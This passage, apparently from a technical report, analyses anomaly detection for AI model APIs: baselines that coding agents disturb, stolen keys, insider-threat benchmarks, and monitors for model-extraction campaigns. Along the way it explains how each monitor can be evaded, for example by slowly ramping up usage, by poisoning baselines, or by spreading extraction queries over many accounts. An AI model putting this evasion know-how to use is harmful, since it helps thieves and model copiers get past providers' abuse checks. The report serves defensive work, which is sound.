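| Total requests | 21,000 | 21,000 | No |
| Input length, cache use and tool calls | Change sharply | Change sharply | No |
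| Gaps between requests | Closed loops | Closed loops | No |
| Hours | Perhaps into the night | Perhaps into the night | Only weakly |
| Spread over keys | Each key gains about 1,500 | One key gains 18,000 | Usually |
| Earlier kinds of request | Probably fall as developers switch | Continue as before | Perhaps |
| Network address | Known offices and homes, or a new server | New address or a proxy | Often |
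| Use from two distant places at once | Unlikely without a remote server | Likely while the developer works | Often |
| Code in the requests | The firm's projects | Someone else's projects | Yes, if the provider may examine it |

The features that best identify an agent don't help distinguish these two cases, because an agent is operating the account in both. It is more helpful to look at how the unusual activity is spread over the keys. When the whole team adopts an agent, each key has a z-score of about 13. When a thief uses one stolen key, that key scores 156 and the other eleven stay normal. But a single developer trying the agent before her colleagues do would look like the thief, and someone who had copied all 12 keys could look like the team. This comparison isn't possible if all the developers share one key.

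Network addresses are not fully reliable either, since a developer may move the agent to a rented server. A new address combined with unfamiliar code would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the developer's old address were still active. Asking the firm is the fastest way to find out, since it knows whether it installed an agent.

### New accounts

A new account has no history, so a detector may flag everything it does as unusual or may not assess it at all. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes an alert for unusual patterns of sensitive data, which is deliberately not triggered on new resources for a certain period. This avoids many false alarms but leaves new resources without that alert during the period.

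Ghantasala and colleagues fill the gap by blending the account's average with that of its peer group:

blended average = (n × own average + κ × peer average) / (n + κ),

where n is the amount of history and κ sets how quickly the account's own behaviour takes over. Suppose a thirteenth developer joins the firm and sends 900 requests a day, while her colleagues average 250. With n in days and κ = 3, her expected count is 575 after three days and 770 after twelve. They also switch off the "never seen before" flags until a user has some minimum history.

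Comparing accounts with a peer average gives little protection against someone who opens thousands of them and keeps activity on each one modest. Usage limits help more because they cap the damage while the provider is still building a baseline. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organisations may start with lower limits, which rise automatically as they build up a usage history. Anthropic describes this as part of its fraud prevention.

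A monthly spending cap is a more useful limit than a cap on requests per minute. The firm's 21,000 requests average only 15 a minute over a full day, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows at least 1,000 a minute on each class of model. At the Claude Mythos 5.1 prices quoted earlier, 18,000 agent calls with the median token counts from TraceLab would cost about $890. That tier's $500 monthly cap would stop them on the first day, whether a thief or the team had sent them.

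### Updates to models and tools

Suppose the firm has used its agent for a month when the agent's maker releases a version that summarises its context earlier. Average input per request drops overnight from 120,000 tokens to 70,000. The drop looks like a serious anomaly compared with the account's history. *METANOIA* (2025), a system for detecting intrusions on computers, treats changes like this as concept drift, meaning that a user's harmless behaviour has changed, for example after the installation of new software.

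A software update usually shows up on many accounts at once, while a theft affects one. The provider can therefore subtract the average change among accounts with the same client program and score only what remains. Ghantasala and colleagues propose watching the whole distribution of anomaly scores with a measure called the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q),

where p and q are the shares of scores in each range this week and last week. If low, medium and high scores made up 90%, 8% and 2% last week and 80%, 12% and 8% this week, the PSI is 0.11. It would be 0 if nothing had changed. A rise confined to one version of one client program points to an update. A thief who happens to start on the same day could still hide among the accounts that changed.

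Old behaviour can also return, as when a firm goes back to an earlier version of its agent or runs a large job once a quarter. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes AnDri, a system that stores several normal patterns and can deactivate and later reactivate them. When a new pattern appears, AnDri tracks how often it recurs to help decide whether it is real drift. This is reasonable for equipment or software, but a thief who runs the same agent every day also produces a frequent new pattern, which AnDri could mistake for drift.

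Customers can prevent some of these alerts by giving notice of planned changes. Anthropic has a form for requesting higher limits, but its purpose is to provide capacity, and the documentation doesn't link it to abuse detection. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* warned that a sharp increase in an organisation's usage could trigger "acceleration limits" and advised customers to increase traffic gradually. The November version no longer includes this warning. Advance notice helps only the team, unlike a limit on growth, which would have slowed the team and the thief equally. The notice should come from an administrator through a separate login, since a thief with a stolen key might otherwise send one.

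### Several operators behind one key

If the firm also runs a large overnight job on the developers' key every second weekday, the key's daily request count alternates between about 3,000 and 21,000. The mean is 12,000 and the standard deviation about 9,000. A day with 21,000 requests is then about one standard deviation above the mean, even if the job did not run that day and a thief sent the extra 18,000.

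A histogram shows this problem as two separate humps. The better remedy is for the customer to give each workload its own key, because a provider that fitted a baseline to each hump would still have to know which one to expect on a given day. The overnight job then has a narrow baseline with a predictable start time, and the standard deviation for the developers' key returns to 400. Anthropic also lets customers set spending and rate limits for each workspace, so the job and the developers can have different limits.

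Separate keys do not help if the operator of a relay controls them, and an honest reseller may have too many customers for separate keys to be practical.

### Cloudflare's baselines and API traffic

Cloudflare (2021) described an anomaly detection engine that learned a baseline for each website and scored how far each visitor's recent behaviour departed from it. The engine had trouble with mixed traffic on sites that served both browsers and mobile apps, because the two behave very differently and both are legitimate. Cloudflare was considering local outlier factor, a method that compares each visitor with the most similar others instead of with the whole site.

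Cloudflare now advises against using the engine on domains that expect large amounts of API traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Bot detection engines*, this is because the engine immediately gives automated requests a score of one, which means certainly automated on Cloudflare's scale of 1 to 99. Almost every request to a model API is automated, including those from the lawyer's chat program, so almost all would score one and the score would not help tell users apart. Cloudflare's *Bot management* says that the company is retiring the engine, accepts no new customers for it, and will serve the same purpose with future behavioural detections.

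Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025) announced the newer approach. The system continuously updates a baseline for each customer's site and looks for departures from it. When it finds one, it either lowers the request's score or attaches a label that the customer can use in blocking rules. On a game company's site, for example, frequent and rapid API calls are normal, but a single user slowly copying the whole list of players in order would be an anomaly. This approach suits an AI provider much better because it does not treat automation itself as an anomaly.

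In one day, Cloudflare's new detections flagged 138 million requests as scraping on five test sites. Cloudflare says its existing score would have missed 34% of them. It doesn't say how many of the flagged requests were legitimate, so that 34% could include false alarms. The comparison with a model API is also imperfect, because a website has many visitors to compare with one another, while an API account may have only one operator.

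Tarre (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence for bot attacks*, that Cloudflare had launched a newer engine, Adaptive Intelligence. It retrains more often than its predecessors, and Cloudflare warns customers that scores can shift as it learns. A provider has to watch for this in its own detectors, because an account's score can change even if the account's behaviour has not. The new engine still predicts whether a client is human, which on a model API reveals little about whether the use is authorised.

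### Abuse inside the baseline

If nobody quarantines the firm's unusual Monday and the account keeps sending 21,000 requests a day, even the robust z-score soon fails. By the following Monday, five of the ten days in the window have the higher count, and the score has dropped from 40 to 0.7. The baseline now includes the theft, and the only visible sign of this is that the alerts have stopped.

A thief who increases usage slowly can avoid triggering an alert. If he sends 100 more requests each weekday than the day before, the ordinary z-score against a rolling ten-day window stays at about 1.1, even though he is sending 4,000 extra requests a day after eight weeks. Against the original window, that volume would score 10, so an older baseline that rolls forward only after someone approves the change is worth keeping.

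*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) looks for people playing on someone else's account in the online game *League of Legends* by comparing an account's recent matches with the 20 before them. The paper warns that long-lasting misuse also enters those 20 matches, which limits the method to short or occasional misuse.

Some scoring methods tolerate bad data much better than others. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on records from a water-treatment testbed. They then added attack records to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of its size, or added noise to some normal records. The table shows F1 scores for seven of the detectors.

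| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder for single records | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Histogram-based score | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.13 |

The most accurate detectors on clean data were among the most fragile. Local outlier factor, the method Cloudflare had considered, fell to about 0.40 when attack records equal to 1% of the training data were added to it. This makes sense because each added record gives later attacks a close neighbour that the detector treats as normal. The isolation forest did not get worse, but it missed 42% of attacks even on clean data.

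These results favour simple methods when nobody can confirm that the history is clean. They may still be too optimistic for API accounts. Ozbek and colleagues set each alert threshold using clean data with labelled attacks, which a provider rarely has for a single customer. A thief can also send far more than 10% of an account's requests. In the example, he sends 18,000 of the 21,000.

Quarantine helps only with abuse the detector has already flagged. *METANOIA* points out a similar circularity in systems that replay old data to avoid forgetting it. If the system could reliably tell which old data were malicious, it would already have solved the detection problem, and if it can't, replaying them may make detection worse.

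Replacing keys regularly gives the provider evidence that does not depend on the baseline. When a firm switches its developers to new keys, its legitimate traffic switches too. Later attempts to use an old key from an unfamiliar address suggest that someone else has a copy, although a forgotten server can also cause them.

### What the provider, a gateway and the customer can each baseline

Many companies put a gateway between their own programs and the model providers. It receives requests from staff and applications, adds the company's key and forwards them to the provider. GitLab's *AI Gateway rate limits* describes a gateway where GitLab configures the limits each provider imposes, and GitLab staff ask Anthropic for increases through a dedicated channel. The provider, the gateway and the customer's security team can all build baselines, but from different records.

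| Position | Can baseline | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | All requests on the account, and similar customers | Which employee or job sent a request, or what else runs on the customer's machines |
| Gateway | Requests by user, team or application, across several providers | Requests that bypass it, and other companies' traffic |
| Customer | Programs and connections on its own machines, staff schedules and planned changes | Details of how a stolen key is used elsewhere |

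Cloud companies can show their customers some of what the provider sees. Microsoft's alerts compare a model's use with its history and flag unusual volume, changes in addresses or client programs, and unexpected tool calls. Microsoft argues that such histories matter because someone who only wants to run up a company's bill can send prompts that look harmless. It warns that its access alert may fire on valid requests after a significant change.

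Customer-side tools treat a jump in volume as a reason to investigate. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* rates a sudden spike in model requests as low severity. The first step in Datadog's *Azure AI service high volume of chat requests* is to check whether the user or service is supposed to be using the model. The customer can find that out in minutes, while the provider would have to infer it.

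The firm can also look for the agent on its own computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates a rule that flags programs, such as a Python interpreter, that have an encrypted web connection open and have started a command shell, directly or through another program. Ordinary developer tools may match this rule too. But if no program on the firm's laptops or servers matched it on Monday, the explanation that the team had adopted a coding agent is unlikely to be right.

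Comparing two sets of records can be more decisive than either baseline. Suppose the firm requires all its requests to pass through its gateway. If the provider counted 21,000 on Monday and the gateway counted 3,000, someone used the key and bypassed the gateway. If both counted 21,000, the firm can use the gateway's records to find which user or application sent the extra 18,000, though an intruder using that user's login would appear under the same name.

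## How behaviour analytics and insider-threat detection have performed

Researchers have tested behavioural monitoring on company employees for more than a decade, far longer than on API accounts. An insider threat can be a malicious employee or an outsider with stolen credentials. In both cases the login is valid, as it is when a thief uses a working API key. Detectors have often ranked most bad cases above most innocent ones, but the short lists they give analysts have rarely consisted mainly of bad cases.

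### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 50 are compromised. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 45 compromised accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. If b is the share of accounts that are compromised, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
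|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 0.045% | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Better detection would hardly help. Catching all 50 compromised accounts would raise precision in the first row from 4.3% to 4.8%.

The table also assumes that the provider checks each account once. If the detector scores every account every day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 3,000 false alerts in 30 days. If it also catches the same 45 compromised accounts once each, precision is 1.5%. A published false-alarm rate therefore means little unless readers know whether it is per event, per day or per person.

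Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be real on a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day that leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but research in power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

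Axelsson did not expect the problem to get easier, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. AI agents used by honest customers now have the same effect on a provider's request log.

Axelsson acknowledged that the calculation is less discouraging for stolen identities, because someone who takes over an account may leave many suspicious events. A thief who runs an agent on a stolen key sends thousands of requests, so the provider can score a whole day's activity instead of judging each request. The provider has much less evidence to combine if the thief only tests the key.

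### Tests on the CERT data

Companies rarely release records of what their staff do, so most researchers use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset. CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, generated it by simulating a company's logins, emails, file access, web visits and use of removable devices. Experts then added the insiders' actions by hand. The sizes below come from *Insight-LLM* (2025) and a review, *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020).

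| Release | Employees | Insiders | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| r4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| r5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% |
| r6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

The first two releases are the popular ones, and precision is far higher on them than it would be in most companies. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) used r4.2 to test a system that combines evidence from several kinds of log. The system found 81.4% of the insiders with a precision of 57.6%, which is consistent with flagging 57 of the 70 insiders and 42 of the 930 innocent employees. Its false-alarm rate was therefore at least 4.5%. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, a provider with 100,000 accounts, about 50 of them compromised, would flag about 41 compromised accounts and 4,500 innocent ones, and its precision would be below 1%.

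The full system raised 6.3 false alerts a day, compared with about 80 for a simpler version. Another configuration raised only 0.42 a day but found almost none of the insiders. The paper wrongly treats these results as evidence from a real company, because the employees in the CERT dataset are simulated.

Results also look too good when the training data come from the same period as the test data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) explains that a random split puts later behaviour into the training data, which hides the changes a detector would face in use. Setting the alert threshold on the test data is a similar fault. *Insight-LLM* and *RMSL* (2025) train on the 2010 data and test on the first half of 2011. *MambaITD* (2025) splits daily sessions 80 to 20, which keeps the periods apart only if the split is in date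 order.

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) used the more realistic r6.2 dataset and kept roughly the last 15% of the data for testing. That part contained 20 malicious user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day), so finding or missing one changes the detection rate by five percentage points. A realistic share of insiders therefore leaves very few cases for measuring detection.

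Splitting the data carefully doesn't guarantee a fair test. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) left a week's gap on each side of every attack in r5.2. But Beadles and Cain chose the weights in their scoring formula by trying combinations on the test data. They also trained mainly on the insiders' own innocent periods, and a company doesn't know in advance which employees will turn out to be insiders.

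Their main finding was that brief attacks showed up mostly through whether there was any activity in a given time slot, while in longer attacks the amount of activity also helped. If a thief tests a stolen key with four tokens at 3 a.m., a provider that compares only spending with the customer's baseline would miss it. A provider that also tracks the customer's quiet hours might catch it, provided that the customer's agents don't work at night.

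*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) argues that the CERT data also make honest employees too predictable, because the simulation draws their activity at random under simple assumptions. False-alarm rates measured on the data are therefore probably too low, yet published rates are still often around 1%. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which proposes a rival benchmark, points out that the CERT data contain no anomalies in login systems, where a stolen account would probably leave traces. Beadles and Cain note that Glasser and Lindauer, who helped create the data, warned against using results on such data to predict performance in practice.

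Language models have had the same trouble with false alarms. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two of them on 385 log entries, four of which were threats. Both models found all four. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged about 10% of the harmless entries, so only 9.4% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 44.5% of the harmless entries, and only 2.3% of its flags were correct. Newer models may well do better. Finding all four threats is weak evidence of reliable detection, because a detector that finds only half of such threats would find all four about once in 16 tries.

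### PRODIGAL and real employees

PRODIGAL was a research system developed in a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues tested it on the records of about 5,500 employees of an unnamed company. Monitoring software on their computers logged about 1,000 actions per person per day.

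A red team, specialists who play the attackers, wrote attacks based on known cases and added them to the records of suitable employees. The researchers received the answers only after producing their results. The September 2012 data contained 13 attackers with 98 malicious user-days, and the October data contained 6 attackers with 44. Malicious user-days made up about 0.08% of the total.

The table shows how many malicious days an analyst would have found by working down the ranked list. The first three rows are from September and the last two from October.

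| Detector | AUC | Top 50 | Top 500 | Top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each day with the employee's other days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Compares each day with everyone else's that day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Looks for the leader of a group stealing files | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| Employee's other days, October | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Leader of a group, October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

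AUC measures how well a detector ranks the whole list of days, but an analyst has time to check only the top. The detector with an AUC of 0.970 found three malicious days among its 500 highest-ranked days, a precision of 0.6%. The detector that looks for a group's leader had an AUC of 0.806 but found 43 in its top 500, a precision of 8.6%, even though it ranked many of the other malicious days no better than chance.

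The group-leader detector did well partly because an attack the red team had inserted, in which three colleagues stole files to start their own company, was very close to what it was designed to detect. Senator and colleagues did not know about the attack when they built the detector. A detector based on web browsing did badly in the same months because the inserted attacks involved little browsing.

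The first two rows use the same algorithm and differ only in what each employee's day is compared with. Comparing it with the employee's own history gave the better AUC, but comparing it with everyone else's activity that day put nearly seven times as many malicious days in the top 500. A provider choosing between comparing an account with its own history and comparing it with other accounts could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure it used, so it would be wise to keep both comparisons.

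Low variation alone is a poor reason to discard a feature, because a feature that is almost constant can still be useful in combination with others. When Senator and colleagues removed the 29 least variable of their 83 features, AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. Cloudflare's system drops combinations of features that barely vary.

Scoring whole months instead of days shortened the list but still left many false alarms. The best method ranked the six October attackers between 30th and 228th among the 5,500 employees, so an analyst would have had to check 228 people to find all six, a precision of 2.6%. But the six worked in two groups of three, and an analyst who found one member could have traced the rest of that group through their messages.

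*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) extended the trial to eight months. For the two October groups, the best detector ranked the first malicious day 17th and 13th among about 150,000 user-days. This is impressive because the inserted actions made up only about 0.5% of the attackers' activity that month. However, the researchers identified the best detector after seeing the answers, and which detector was best changed from month to month.

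*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by combining many detectors without using information about which activity was an attack. Over 16 months and 54 inserted attacks of 28 kinds, the combined score had a monthly AUC between 0.75 and 0.93, usually close to that of the month's best detector. In most comparisons, it also had a higher AUC than detectors designed for particular kinds of attack, although those detectors often ranked a few matching days higher. A company that doesn't know what attack to expect has good reason to prefer the combination.

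All these precision figures depend on the assumption that the real employees were innocent. Some of them may have been stealing files too, in which case a few of the "false" alerts were correct. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from measuring true precision or the true false-alarm rate.

### Facade at Google

Since 2018, Google has used a system called Facade to look for insider threats. To test it, Kantchelian and colleagues asked fifteen employees to spend two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. The volunteers used their own accounts and chose their own methods. They generated 980 attack-related events, while Google records about 10 billion events a year after removing repeats. The baseline model's training data ended 90 days before the exercise began.

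Facade identified attackers with a false-alarm rate below 0.01% per user per day. With Google's more than 100,000 employees, that is roughly ten false alerts a day, which was also the researchers' budget for investigations. If all fifteen volunteers had attacked in the same two weeks and Facade had caught every one, precision would have been about 10%. An analyst could cope with that, because the list would contain only about 155 names.

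For single events, such as opening one sensitive document, the false-alarm rate was as low as 0.0003%. Even that rate would produce about 80 false alerts a day at Google, so it is important to group events by employee. Kantchelian and colleagues accept that such low rates mean missing more attacks. They work for Google, and their test included only fifteen attackers, all employees interested in security.

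Facade describes each document or internal website by the people who have used it before, and each employee by the people they work with, based on shared meetings, code reviews and managers. Two neural networks convert these descriptions into lists of numbers, and the score is the distance between them. Facade makes little use of volume. Training needs no examples of attacks, because the networks learn to separate real pairs of employee and document from mismatches made by shuffling those pairs.

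In effect, Facade learns a ratio called lift:

lift = P(employee and document together) / (P(employee) × P(document)).

Suppose a chip design accounts for one in 100,000 document views across the company, but one in 1,000 among hardware engineers. Their lift is 100, so it is normal for them to open the file. If the design accounts for one in 10 million views among sales staff, their lift is 0.01, so it is suspicious for them to open it. The file's rarity across the company is the same in both cases, so rarity alone does not raise an alert.

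Facade scores an employee's day or week by grouping similar actions and adding up the highest score from each group. A hundred visits to one odd website therefore count about as much as one visit, while three different kinds of odd access count for more. This method would suit AI agents, which repeat similar requests many times.

### When unusual does not mean malicious

Facade's design partly addresses an older criticism of anomaly detection. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A model trained on normal traffic can measure how much an event differs from past traffic, but whether the event is an attack depends on its purpose and on what the organisation allows, and the model has learned neither of these. Normal traffic also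 varies so much that unusual but harmless events are always common, and analysts have to spend time on every false alarm.

For example, the z-score of 45 for the 12 developers who adopt a coding agent correctly shows a large change, but no improvement in the statistics would make it evidence of theft.

A Stanford lecture that cites the paper lists some remedies: narrowing the detector's task, classifying known kinds of behaviour instead of looking for outliers, combining measurements over suitable periods, filtering alerts afterwards, and giving analysts more context. Later systems have tried several of these.

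Combining detectors can greatly improve precision if their errors are independent. Suppose the provider with 100,000 accounts requires two detectors to agree, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are unrelated, they flag about 40 compromised accounts and 10 innocent ones, and precision rises from 4% to 80%. But a new coding agent can trip both detectors because it changes an account's volume, request length and hours of activity all at once. If 30% of the innocent accounts that trip the first detector also trip the second, about 300 false alerts remain and precision is only 12%. A change in network address would be a better second signal than another measure of volume.

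Comparing users with their peers can explain changes that affect many people. Facade discards a suspicious event if several employees with similar colleagues did much the same thing around the same time, because they probably shared a business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this safe because compromising several employees is much harder than compromising one. That assumption would be dangerous on a model API, where someone running a distillation campaign can open hundreds of accounts and give them the same task, and Facade's rule would treat the accounts' similarity as a sign of innocence.

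Analysts' decisions can provide the missing information about what an organisation allows. Splunk's model, for example, learns from alerts that analysts have marked as false. This feedback works best for recurring events. A detector can learn from it that a customer's nightly job is harmless, but an analyst still has to assess the job the first time it runs.

Another response is to delay action under a waiting-time policy, which *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes as an alternative to acting on every signal. Waiting is reasonable when the suspected harm is small, but with a stolen key, a day's delay could cost the customer more than $100,000.

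### Real cases and vendors' claims

Tests with staged attacks can't show what share of real insiders monitoring would find. CERT keeps a database of more than 1,000 real cases, and its staff used case studies to write PRODIGAL's attacks. About two thirds of known insider schemes developed in less than a month, according to CERT figures quoted by Goldberg and colleagues. But a case collection includes only insiders whom somebody noticed, so slow or careful ones, who are the hardest to detect with a baseline, are probably underrepresented.

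Within weeks of its introduction, Google's Facade monitoring system uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody had suspected, including early reconnaissance for an attack. This is direct evidence that monitoring can find real cases that people have missed, but calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the cases Facade missed.

Vendors sometimes quote much more favourable results. Splunk, which sells UEBA software, describes a 2021 experiment at Xi'an University of Architecture and Technology in which a UEBA system processed 530 events and raised 103 alerts. Splunk reports that one of 78 alerts was false and calls this a false positive rate of 2.13%, but one in 78 is 1.3%. Splunk also doesn't explain why it counts 78 alerts when the system raised 103.

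Even a corrected figure would be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. It is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of innocent events that the system flagged. If the other 77 alerts were right, at least 15% of the events in the test were real anomalies, nearly 300 times the share of compromised accounts in the provider example. When anomalies are that common, even a mediocre detector would have high precision.

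*UEBA (User and Entity Behavior Analytics)*, a guide from Exabeam, which also sells such software, is more cautious. It calls false positives a "significant concern", particularly soon after installation and in environments that change a lot, and recommends observing users for several weeks before raising any alerts. Customers adopting AI agents create such an environment, and several weeks is a long time for a provider to go without alerts on a new account.

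None of the tests above measured how well a baseline works for an AI agent. The CERT data cover 2010 and 2011, the PRODIGAL records end in February 2014, and Facade scores only human users. A vendor that now offers to baseline agents can't cite these results as evidence that its product works, because an agent's behaviour can change with each new task or software version.

### What carries over to API accounts

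The base-rate arithmetic and the lesson from PRODIGAL about AUC both apply unchanged to API accounts. A provider should judge a detector by how many bad accounts are among the 50 or 500 that its analysts can check. Combining different detectors is also likely to help, particularly because a provider faces several kinds of abuse and doesn't know which will come next.

Facade's very low false-alarm rate is unlikely to carry over to a model API provider. It depends on knowing who works with whom and who normally uses each document, and a provider knows little of this about its customers' staff. A customer's own security team is better placed because it could compare the project in a request with the developer's usual projects, much as Facade compares documents with employees.

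Some API abuse should be easier to notice than an insider. The thief in the earlier example sent 18,000 of an account's 21,000 requests, while malicious actions made up only about 0.5% of the activity of PRODIGAL's attackers. But honest agents cause equally large jumps in requests. A distillation campaign that sends six requests per account per day is more like an insider, and detecting it requires considering the accounts together.

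Providers can also learn from customer reports, which employers mostly lack. A customer whose key has been stolen will often notice the bill and complain, which gives the provider a confirmed case with dates. Customers can also confirm that a sudden rise in usage came from their own agent. These labels are incomplete, because small thefts may go unnoticed and nobody complains about a fraudulent account, but they would let a provider measure precision on real alerts.

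A provider could also repeat the PRODIGAL trial on its own traffic. A red team would use the keys of consenting customers, with some members running coding agents and others only checking that the keys work. The provider would train the detector only on traffic from earlier months and would not tell the people running it which keys the red team used. The test should include many customers who have just adopted an agent, because a detector that flags every new agent would catch the red team's agents but also raise false alarms on these customers.

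## Finding accounts run by one operator

An operator who spreads a distillation campaign over thousands of accounts can keep each account's activity close to normal. Moonshot's accounts, for example, averaged six requests a day. Comparing an account with its own baseline or its peer group then helps little, so the provider has to find something the accounts have in common.

Combining accounts could reveal a campaign that is too subtle to detect in any single account, but the provider has to know which accounts to combine. Suppose each account in a campaign departs from the norm on some feature by 0.3 standard deviations, far too little to flag. If the accounts vary independently, K of them together depart by 0.3 × √K standard deviations, or 2.1 for 50 accounts and 9.5 for 1,000. But if the provider picked the 1,000 highest scores among 100,000 honest accounts, their combined score would be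 about 84 standard deviations by chance.

A provider can sometimes identify accounts run by one operator from shared payment methods or network addresses, as happened with DeepSeek's accounts. Without such links, the provider has only the requests and their timing.

### Monitors for single accounts

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presented an early detector of model copying that checks each customer's images separately. It was used to protect two image classifiers, for handwritten digits and traffic signs. For each new image, PRADA finds the most similar earlier image from the same customer that the classifier put in the same class, and records the distance between the two. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. The copying methods of the time altered images by fixed steps, so many of their distances were nearly equal. Once PRADA has about 100 distances,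 it calculates their Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the statistic is too low.

On the digit classifier, PRADA detected every attack after 120 to 5,560 queries, with no false alarms on simulated honest customers. On the traffic-sign classifier, it missed one of the four attacks at the threshold that avoided all false alarms.

PRADA's assumption that attackers send artificial images does not always hold. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA misses KnockoffNets, a copying method that sends ordinary pictures from another collection. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) retested PRADA on written questions and found that it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not help tell the two groups apart. Juuti and colleagues had also acknowledged that an attacker could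 avoid detection by dividing the queries among enough customer accounts.

### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Liu and colleagues proposed testing a window of traffic without asking which account sent each request. An encoder, a small language model, turns every request into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The detector then compares 1,500 incoming requests with past honest ones using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

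MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If the two sets come from the same mix of requests, the result is close to zero. If the averages are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.42, the result is 0.06. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest traffic with other honest traffic, so it needs no examples of attacks.

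The false-alarm rate was 0.3%. The detector caught 59% of windows in which attackers sent 5% of the requests, 93.7% when they sent 10%, and all of them when they sent 25% or more. It needed large windows to do this. In a test on a subset of the data, with attackers again sending 5% of the requests, detection rose from 1% with 100 requests per window to 74% with 1,500.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Most of the honest requests came from public datasets, such as film reviews and news stories, which vary much less than a provider's traffic. The reference also came from the same data as the test, so the test didn't include any change in traffic over time. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran the same kind of test on real chat traffic with a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, and the actual rate was 11.6%.

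The reference also has to be free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues made attack queries 5% of it, the false alarm rate on honest windows rose to 62.7%. The detection rate for windows with the same 5% share fell to 0.3%, because the reference now resembled those windows more than it resembled honest traffic. Even a correct alarm shows only that the window contains a campaign, so the provider still has to find the accounts behind it.

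### Groups that ask about the same things

In two studies, Khilar, an independent researcher, tried to find accounts run by one operator, first from the content of their requests and then from the timing. Both studies used only synthetic campaigns, so the results show how well the methods work against campaigns that Khilar designed.

The content study appeared in October 2026 and uses WildChat's chatbot conversations, treating each coded network address as an account. Khilar designed the monitor on about a million messages, then froze the design and ran it once on data from 17 later weeks. For the main test, Khilar added a campaign of 50 accounts, which together sent about 1,640 questions a week, or about 33 each, from a public set of computer-generated maths problems. Khilar matched each account's volume to that of ordinary users.

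The monitor works through five steps each week:

1. An encoder turns each question into numbers that reflect its topic.
2. The monitor combines each account's questions into a topic fingerprint. It lays several hundred random wave patterns across the space of topics and adds up where on each wave the questions fall. Questions on one topic reinforce each other, and questions on scattered topics mostly cancel out.
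3. It adjusts each fingerprint for the previous four weeks of traffic, so that a topic everyone asks about does not count as unusual.
4. It compares the remaining departures for every pair of accounts and picks out the group whose departures agree best.
5. It scores this group and raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Khilar's most robust version compares only the direction of the departures in step 4 and ignores their size. Suppose the fingerprints measured just two topics, maths and cooking, and that account A departs from normal by (8, 1), account B by (2, 0.2) and account C by (1, 9). The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between two departures, which is 1.00 for A and B but 0.23 for A and C. B therefore counts as a close match for A even though its departure is only a quarter as large. A version that also uses size can be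 misled by a single honest user who asks only about chemistry homework.

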